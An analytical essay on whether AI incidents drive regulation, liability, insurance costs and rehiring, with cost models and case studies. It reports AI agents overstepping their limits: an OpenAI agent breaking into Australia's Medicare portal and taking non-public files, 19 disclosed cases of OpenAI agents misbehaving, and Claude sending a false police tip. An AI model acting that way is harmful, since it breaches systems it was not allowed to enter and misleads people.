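The most important evidence would come from people who have lost work to AI. Most experiments ask people to react to a statement or a video, and their answers may reveal little about what they would do after a layoff. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) describes a plan to measure support for regulating AI separately from support for redistribution and taxes on capital. Asking people the same questions before and after AI replaced them, and recording how they voted, would show whether they turned against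 delegation, asked for compensation or blamed somebody else.

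## Do visible harms produce regulation in time?

Anger about a technology is more likely to become law when something has visibly gone wrong. Political scientists call such an occasion a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, narrowed it in a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set out his definition. A potential focusing event

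- is sudden and fairly rare;
- does harm, or shows that harm is possible;
- affects a particular place or group of people;
- comes to the attention of policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

### From disaster to law

Attention after a disaster is mostly critical, which hurts those who benefit from the existing rules. Campaigners call the disaster a policy failure and propose a remedy, often one they already had. Birkland points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that their opponents gain from delay, because alarm fades and people start to notice what the remedy would cost. He generally looks for effects within two years of a disaster and stresses that there may be none.

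Two American cases show how much the time from harm to enforced rule can vary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed an aviation security law within ten weeks, and federal staff had taken over passenger screening within 14 months. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in March 1989. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which became law 17 months after the accident. But under the act's phase-out of single-hulled tankers, the first had to leave service nearly six years after the spill, and the last almost 26 years after it.

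Other events draw much attention but lead to no new law. DeLeo and colleagues cite American school shootings, after which each side heavily promotes its own account of the problem. They also report that a single event rarely leads to a new policy, and that new policies more often follow a series of similar events. Even a new law may do little more than add money to existing programmes.

### The Medicare breach

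The clearest AI case so far began on 19 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the first steps from emails and text messages released to parliament, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the public disclosure.

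| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 19 June 2026 | |
| OpenAI records the breach internally | by 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | at least 29 |
| The government tells the public | by 24 September | up to 14 |
| The government proposes a regulator and penalties | 10 November | about 47 |
| Law | planned for 2027 | |
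| Enforcement | not begun | |

Most of the delay before the public found out came from OpenAI, which discovered the breach only when it reviewed its agents' past activity. The government also caused some of the delay. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days.

The breach was sudden, had an obvious culprit and involved an institution that every Australian knows. It did not meet Birkland's last condition, because OpenAI knew weeks before anyone else, but the delay seems to have made people angrier. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations.

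Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes government plans for a dedicated regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents rapidly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. Yet Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so the response was larger than the harm, a combination that Petillo and his co-authors consider especially valuable.

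A duty to report would remove only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to notify the government within three days of discovering the breach, the agency would have learned of it at least 26 days earlier. Only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

It is also unclear whether the new rules would reduce delegation. The announced plans don't limit how much work a ministry or company may hand to AI. The minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, suggested that the government should use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems before others do. That may be sensible, but it could increase the government's use of AI in response to an AI incident.

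### Congress and the voluntary accord

In the United States, incidents have led to many bills but no federal law. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the bill to an earlier cyber incident involving an OpenAI model.

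More disclosures followed. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some government sites. In one July case, Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police treated the tip as spam but objected to waiting about two months to learn the truth. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A company can impose such a limit on itself almost at once, but it can also lift it at any time.

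Congress reacted more slowly. By mid-September, senators from both parties wanted a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But none of the 11 bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

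Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January. If the companies keep to this timetable, the auditors will be in place about three months after the accord. However, Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

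By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main difference | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | no binding federal safety standards | before Congress |
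| MONITOR Act | developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | government staff test models inside the companies | discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer. Its sponsors cite recent incidents as a reason for urgency in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). These three bills came about four and a half months after the July bill, and none has become law. California, New York and Illinois are further ahead and have passed laws that cover safety plans and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

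Unlike the Australian plans, one of these bills, the SAFE AI Act, could limit delegation directly. It would let the regulator cap how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In the earlier reconstruction of AI's reach and its limits, this would lower the growth rate *a* instead of raising the conversion rate *b*, and Meadows considers slowing growth the more powerful kind of change. But the bill would apply to the companies that develop AI, so it would not restrict a bank that used an approved model for all its lending decisions.

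Safety rules might even increase delegation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that people adopt a technology more slowly when they don't trust it, and that transparency and accountability help maintain trust. If regulation made AI agents more reliable, companies would have one less reason to keep people in charge. This would create a reinforcing loop in which more delegation causes more incidents (+), incidents lead to safety rules (+), rules make AI more trustworthy (+), and trust encourages delegation (+).

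### Lobbying and the reaction to it

Laws may be weak partly because the companies they would restrain have money and access to government. The Brookings article, from May 2025, describes technology executives travelling with Trump to the Middle East and taking senior posts in the administration. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but told it in 2025 that there was no need for any. By December 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were again calling for standards, this time to keep people in control of AI.

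The companies may still be trying to weaken the rules, since a company that supports regulation can help to write it. They may also be able to spend more on elections. Veronica Irwin, whose analysis Hashim and colleagues cite, expects AI campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed that in the 2026 midterms. Her forecast doesn't show how many votes in Congress the money would change.

There is better evidence on one particular goal, which is to stop states from making their own AI rules. Technology companies generally prefer one national standard to fifty, especially if the national one is weak. Over 19 months, the proposals in Congress moved away from this:

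- In May 2025, Congress was considering a bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years, according to Brookings.
- In June 2026, a draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have blocked it for three, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
- In July 2026, the original FRONTIER Act still aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
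- In December 2026, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It gives some support to the argument that capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, can provoke opposition. Resentment of the industry's influence became part of the campaign for binding rules. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told the Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

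The summer's incidents may explain more of the shift than resentment of lobbying does, and sponsors can easily drop a provision from a draft. Still, the simulation of power concentration described earlier left out any backlash against lobbying because its author thought it would come too slowly. These bills changed in less than two years, which suggests that such models should include this backlash, although it is still unknown whether it can produce a law.

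### Regulatory delays and the speed of AI

In November 2026, METR estimated that AI time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. The table shows how much time horizons would grow during various delays if that pace continued.

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
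| Medicare breach to public disclosure | 3.2 months | 1.8 times |
| Medicare breach to proposal | 4.7 months | 2.5 times |
| September 11 attacks to federal passenger screening | 14 months | 15 times |
| Exxon Valdez spill to Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | 26 times |
| Waiting period for most of the SAFE AI Act | 18 months | 32 times |

Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. After the waiting period in the last row, they would manage tasks of up to 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. If Congress didn't pass the act until June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, when time horizons would be about 100 times as long as in December 2026. A rule written for today's agents could be badly out of date by then.

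A power to halt dangerous models can apply to systems that don't exist yet, which a list of banned uses may not cover. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers of this kind almost immediately, while the 18-month wait would apply to most of the rest of the act.

People also may not hand over work as fast as time horizons grow. In the earlier reconstruction, AI's reach can't settle if every response lags by more than 1/*a*. If unrestrained reach doubled every 3.6 months, that limit would be about five months, and even the Australian government took almost that long to make a proposal. If it doubled every two years, the limit would be nearly three years, and a law passed as quickly as the Oil Pollution Act might be quick enough. Whether regulation arrives in time therefore depends heavily on whether delegation grows as fast as models improve or only as fast as institutions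 change their habits. The slow adoption that Citadel Securities describes would give legislators much more time than they would have if delegation kept pace with METR's figure.

### Harms that people don't report

Most steps towards gradual disempowerment would not cause an incident. A ministry that stops training its own analysts has no breach to disclose and no angry victims, and the change may take ten years. Such a change fits almost no part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. A government could therefore respond well to every rogue agent and still do nothing about the loss of influence that the maps describe.

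Slow problems can also reach the agenda through what Kingdon calls indicators, regular measurements such as the unemployment rate. DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 didn't qualify as a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor local, yet it profoundly affected the attention of Congress and the press. They also find that rapidly worsening indicators can have much the same effect as a disaster. Job losses therefore have a fair chance of attracting attention, since governments publish employment figures every month. There is no comparable figure for how many official decisions were seriously considered by a person.

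One attempt to measure a less visible harm looks at what happens in conversations with AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that protects users' privacy. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could

- give users false beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that somebody is persecuting them;
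- replace users' moral judgements with the AI's, for example by declaring a partner "toxic";
- lead users to act against their own values, for example by writing private messages that they send word for word.

Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 severe cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, so a change in who gave feedback could explain it.

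The most important finding for regulation is that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of harm. Unlike the botched calls at the call centre, this harm could produce approval instead of complaints. If companies train their models on such ratings, the models may learn to cause more of it. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

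After sending messages that Claude had drafted, a few users regretted it, writing that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. A rating given during the conversation would miss this regret, so companies would learn more by asking again some weeks later. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge a less worrying explanation for the high ratings, which is that some people may want to defer to somebody else.

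The study covers only part of what the maps describe. It measures the potential for harm in single conversations, and its definition excludes most loss of skill, such as forgetting how to navigate without GPS. The definition might also exclude an official who could no longer assess a budget without AI, though such officials are central to Sahoo's argument. The study also doesn't show that anyone lost influence over a company or a government.

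It does show that researchers can measure a harm that users don't complain about. If several companies published such figures every quarter, in a form outsiders could check, a sharp rise might attract attention before a disaster. The auditors due by 31 December could in principle do the checking, but their task under the accord is to monitor the safety of models. A model can pass every safety test while its users stop making their own decisions.

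## Do liability and insurance costs keep humans in charge?

A company may have to pay for its AI's mistakes even if legislators do nothing, because people harmed by them can already sue. In principle, this forms a balancing loop. More autonomous AI causes more losses (+), losses raise damages and insurance premiums (+), higher costs make human staff or human review worth paying for (+), and more human involvement makes AI less autonomous (−). The loop's strength depends mainly on how often AI makes mistakes compared with people and how much of the harm the company has to pay for.

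### When a person is worth the money

A company that only wants to keep its costs down will automate a task if

AI cost + expected liability for AI errors < wage + expected liability for human errors

Expected liability is the error rate, times the harm per error, times the share of that harm the company pays.

Suppose a person does a task for $30 and gets it wrong 1% of the time, while AI does it for $2 and gets it wrong 5% of the time. Each error does $1,000 of harm, and the company pays for all of it. On average, the person costs $30 + $10 = $40 per task and the AI costs $2 + $50 = $52, so the person keeps the job. The AI becomes cheaper if its error rate falls below 3.8%. It also becomes cheaper if the company pays for only half of the harm, because the person then costs $35 and the AI $27. At the original error rates, the person keeps the job only if the company pays for more than 70%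 of the harm.

Uncertainty about how often an AI system fails can favor keeping a person in charge, because an insurer may charge more than the expected loss. If it charged twice the expected loss, the AI's error rate would have to fall below 1.9% for automation to save money.

A company can also let AI do the task and pay someone to check it. Suppose a reviewer paid $40 an hour spends 12 minutes on each task, at a cost of $8, and catches 80% of the AI's errors.

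| AI error rate | Person alone | AI alone | AI with careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $52 | $20 |
| 3% | $40 | $32 | $16 |
| 1% | $40 | $12 | $12 |
| 0.5% | $40 | $7 | $11 |

So even at a 5% error rate, liability protects the reviewer's job but not the original worker's. The original worker would have spent 45 minutes on the task at the same hourly pay. Below a 1% error rate, review costs more than it saves. If the AI's error rate halved every year, it would fall from 5% to 1% in about two years and four months. Reviewers who no longer do the task may also become worse at spotting mistakes, like the staff in the call-centre example. At a 5% error rate, review costs more than it saves if they catch fewer than 16% of errors.

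Once AI makes fewer errors than people, liability favours automation. At an AI error rate of 0.5%, the person costs $33 more than the AI, and would cost $78 more if courts raised damages to $10,000 per error. Higher damages therefore protect people's jobs only in tasks where AI still makes more errors than people.

The loop itself also has a gap, because delegation strengthens the pressure only if something makes each error more expensive as AI spreads. A company that automates twice as many tasks can expect about twice the losses, but the comparison for each task stays the same. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes one way errors could become more expensive. A badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line can pass an entire defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Insurers find such losses much harder to absorb than the scattered mistakes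 of individual workers.

A slow loss of expertise, as in the ministry that stops training its analysts, gives nobody a reason to sue, so it never enters the comparison.

### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to refund the difference and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal held the airline liable because the chatbot was part of its website, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

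The ruling makes it harder for a company to reduce the share of harm it pays for by blaming the software, but it doesn't make an AI error more expensive than the same error by an employee. The tribunal also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, so a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly might still have a defense. Moffatt waited 15 months for a fairly small sum. If only half of the people harmed made a claim, the company in the earlier example would pay for half of the harm and would automate.

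A German court has since ruled the same way. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered a cosmetic surgery business to stop its chatbot from falsely describing two doctors as specialists. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the judgment was not yet final in June. The case was about stopping false advertising, so it is little guide to what a court would award someone who had suffered a serious loss.

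A Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. Google made the AI itself, so the case doesn't settle whether a company is liable when it rents a model from another company.

As of June, DLA Piper knew of no comparable American ruling on company chatbots. But in 2025 California passed a law, AB 316, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

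### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes, even if the company was not at fault. The directive doesn't cover lost money.

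Because of that exception, the directive would give nothing to a European in Moffatt's position, whose loss was purely financial, or to someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system. The directive may give the maker of a medical robot a strong reason to keep people involved, but it gives a bank or an insurance office a much weaker one.

The revised directive may not help many injured people either. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the law professor Andrea Bertolini says the revision keeps the limitations that made the old rules largely ineffective. The original 1985 directive led to few cases and fewer successful claims.

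The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. This year's incidents with AI agents revived calls for such a law. Jahangir (2026) discussed the idea with a supporter in the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parliament's centrist parties were divided over such a law.

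### Exclusions and specialist cover

Until recently, companies' ordinary business insurance covered AI-related losses because nothing in the policy excluded them, an arrangement known as "silent" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, drafted an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was used could be enough to remove cover.

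An insurer that files for an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to use it. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted a lawyer who expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead, because broad exclusions would put customers off. Insurers that cover cyberattacks were mostly clarifying their policies rather than excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But some were considering exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once and for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed.

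Meanwhile, a small market for specialist AI insurance is growing. Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per customer in January, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for smaller businesses that goes on sale on 1 January 2027. It covers cases in which an AI agent acts without the required approval, so businesses will be able to insure against this kind of loss of control.

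There is little public data on these costs. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial" and explains that technology companies can add AI to a standard policy whose price depends on things like revenue, number of staff and past claims. An insurer that prices this way gives its customers no discount for careful review. In the earlier example, a company that paid the same premium with or without a reviewer would save $8 a task by dismissing the reviewer.

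AIUC tries to avoid this problem. Fortune (2025) described how auditors try to make a company's agents leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and how the price of cover reflects the results. This rewards safety, but a company could pass the audit by improving its software instead of keeping people involved.

Insurance costs may also be too small to save jobs. In a survey that CSIS cites, more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. A 10% increase on a $100,000 annual premium is $10,000, far less than a reviewer's salary.

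### A brake or an accelerator

CSIS warns that many businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. The sponsor of its report, the nonprofit Fathom, has an interest in the outcome because it developed one of the remedies the report recommends. The prediction is plausible for a hospital or an engineering firm whose customers demand proof of insurance. But two insurance law scholars cited in the report, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think such fears are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a market for dedicated AI insurance will probably develop.

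Exclusions could even encourage some companies to automate. A firm with $200,000 in assets and no insurance can pay only a fifth of a $1 million claim, and its victims bear the rest. Its owners may use AI that a richer company would consider too risky.

AI developers leave most of the risk with the businesses that use their models. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI protects customers against copyright and similar claims. In the earlier example, AI costs $2 a task and causes $50 of expected harm. Even if the whole $2 went to the developer, the company using the AI could recover no more than 4% of its expected losses. It would still bear at least 96%, well above the 70% at which the person keeps the job, unless it could pass the losses on to others. Some companies do this, such as JPMorgan,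 which leaves its clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA.

The number of American lawsuits involving AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures that Insurance Journal attributes to the insurance broker Gallagher. This growth should increase the pressure to keep humans in charge. But about 23% of the cases were patent and copyright claims, and having a person check an AI system's answers does little to protect its developer from a claim that it trained the system on stolen books.

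If insurers solve their pricing problem, businesses may delegate more to AI. More AI use leads to more claims (+), claims give insurers better data (+), better data makes cover cheaper and easier to get (+), and cheaper cover encourages more AI use (+). CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents partly for this reason. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. If AI insurance took as long, the lack of cover might slow some industries considerably, but CSIS wants to shorten that period.

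Insurers adopt AI exclusions at different times, and state regulators don't all approve the same wording, so researchers could compare similar companies with and without AI cover. If the companies that lost cover kept more staff or gave reviewers more time, that would suggest exclusions do help keep humans in charge. If they carried on automating without insurance, the exclusions would mostly have moved the losses onto victims.

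### Caps and shields

Governments have capped liability when it threatened a technology they wanted. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts that American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators responsible for accidents and required them to carry insurance, with the government helping to cover losses beyond it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that the act capped liability at the most insurance the industry could get. Under a cap of, say, $20 billion, the industry would pay for only a fifth of an accident that did $100 billion of harm.

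The system did preserve some pressure for safety. Insurers inspect each reactor site and charge more for the riskier ones, and their ratings match the nuclear regulator's fairly well. So insurers can still price other losses carefully when the worst ones are capped. In July 2026, insurers and researchers, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed about $500 million of private cover for AI, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS would add federal money above that.

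The comparison with nuclear power is limited because America has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while companies have built AI into millions of business processes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident". A liability cap would also not affect small claims like Moffatt's, which are closer to the everyday decisions that companies delegate to AI.

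Legal shields for approved AI systems would apply to those decisions. Under an Ohio bill that was still in committee in August, a company would be presumed not liable for certain harms if a licensed body had verified its AI. Connecticut has passed a milder version, a pilot that starts in July 2027 and lets courts treat verification as evidence.

Such shields reduce human involvement, but whether they protect the public depends on why they change a company's decision. In the earlier example, verification that cut the AI's error rate from 5% to 3% would lower its cost to $32, and the company would automate because the AI had become safer. A shield that halved the company's liability without changing the error rate would also lead it to automate, but its customers would suffer five times as many errors as before.

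### Sign-off without control

Companies could also meet their legal duties by having a person approve AI decisions without giving that person the time, information or authority to reject them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Suppose an employee paid $40 an hour approves 200 AI decisions an hour. Each approval takes 18 seconds and costs 20 cents, and the employee catches 2% of the errors. On its own, this is a poor substitute for the 12-minute review. But suppose a record of human approval, careful or not, persuades courts that the company took reasonable care, and halves what the company has to pay.

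| AI error rate | Careful review | Quick sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15 | $26.70 |
| 2% | $12 | $12 |
| 1% | $11 | $7.10 |

If human approval had no effect on liability, the company would keep the careful reviewer until the AI's error rate fell to 1%. If approval reduced its liability, the company would switch to quick sign-off at 2%. Rules that reward a company merely for having a human present can therefore lead it to end careful review sooner than rules that make it pay for every error.

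Quick sign-off also hides delegation from anyone trying to measure it, because an office that approves every AI recommendation would still record that a person made each decision.

Insurers have begun to notice that human safeguards can fail in this way. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to change their terms and prices as those safeguards become less effective. But cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In a study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and didn't consistently enforce their security requirements.

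An insurer could test whether a reviewer has real control by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewer catches. It could also ask how long each review takes, how often reviewers overrule the AI, and what happens to them when they do. If it charged a company more when its reviewers approved everything, the company would have to pay for its lack of oversight before anyone got hurt.

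## Do AI failures bring human workers back?

AI errors can drive away a company's customers and require repairs and staff time, even if nobody sues. In principle, these losses create a balancing loop: more automation leads to more errors (+), errors lead to losses (+), losses lead the company to restore human roles (+), and restored roles reduce automation (−).

AI failures bring human workers back only if someone notices the errors and traces them to the AI, rather than to a faulty product or an unusually busy month. Hiring people must also cost less than fixing the problem with a better model. Several companies have publicly reversed course on automation, but some of them later resumed it.

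### What happened after the famous reversals

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted an "error" and withdrew the cuts, Information Age reported. Staff could keep their jobs, move to other jobs at the bank or leave, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

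The mistake was discovered quickly because the staff were still answering the calls and had a union to argue for them. A company that let its team shrink over several years might have nobody left who knew how many calls to expect.

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is probably the most famous case, but it is misleading. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could replace 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 he said the approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again (Fortune, 2025). But PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a test in which people would log in and work remotely, much like Uber drivers. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outside contractors. So the recruits were mainly meant to replace other people, not the AI.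 Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work* reports that a spokesperson called the pilot "a small test" and denied that it signalled a reversal.

By February 2026, Klarna was recruiting customers as part-time agents (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). CX Dive reported that Siemiatkowski still planned to reduce both headcount and outsourcing in the long term, with AI answering easy questions and human help becoming a "VIP experience". Computer Weekly reported that Klarna's workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 to below 3,000, and that AI was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

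AI wasn't the only reason for Klarna's original cuts either. Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future* reports that the company cut its staff by 39% over two years to stem losses that Siemiatkowski blamed partly on his own overhiring.

Taco Bell had second thoughts about its drive-through voice AI but later expanded it. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) reports that the system, then used at more than 500 drive-throughs, accepted orders for 18,000 cups of water and for dishes from other restaurants' menus. It is now in more than 890 American restaurants, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. The supplier says that the system takes orders at least as fast as people do and that restaurants using it keep their employees longer. Restaurant Dive reports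 that McDonald's ended a similar test with IBM in 2024 but now plans to explore automated ordering again.

Ford offers better evidence that failures can bring people back. In June 2026 the carmaker admitted that automated quality systems had fallen short. Over the previous three years it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Many were former employees, but headlines about 350 "rehired" engineers overstate the number who returned. Ford's chief executive said that the fall in warranty and recall costs was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that Ford also topped the mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality for the first time in 16 years.

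Ford could measure its errors through warranty claims, and it needed knowledge that its design requirements didn't contain. But it kept the AI, and says that combining AI with experienced engineers improved quality. The engineers' return corrected how Ford used AI without necessarily reducing how much AI it used.

Tesla had a similar problem with factory robots in 2018, when it was struggling to build enough Model 3 cars. Elon Musk called excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla has since been developing humanoid robots for factory work.

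### How common reversals are

Companies don't always announce when they reverse AI-related job cuts, so how often this happens "is hard to know" (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*). Most of the available figures come from firms that sell services to employers. These include surveys by Robert Half (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*), Orgvue (TechIntelPro), Careerminds (The HR Digest) and SHL (SmarterArticles, 2026, *AI Rebounding*).

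| Surveyor | What it sells | Who the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | staffing services | US hiring managers whose organisations cut jobs because of AI | 32% had to reinstate the same or similar roles |
| Orgvue | workforce software | organisations that cut jobs expecting AI savings | 32% rehired staff |
| Careerminds | help for laid-off workers | organisations that laid people off in favour of AI | 68% rehired for at least a quarter of the roles |
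| SHL | talent tests | employed American adults | 19% said AI had replaced them and their employer had asked them back |

The SHL result can't be right for the American workforce as a whole. Nineteen per cent of roughly 160 million employed Americans is about 30 million people. Hong cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers attributed about 55,000 announced job cuts to AI in 2025 and 121,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Even if the true total were ten times as high, it would be below two million. Perhaps respondents counted a change of duties as being replaced, or the sample was unusual.

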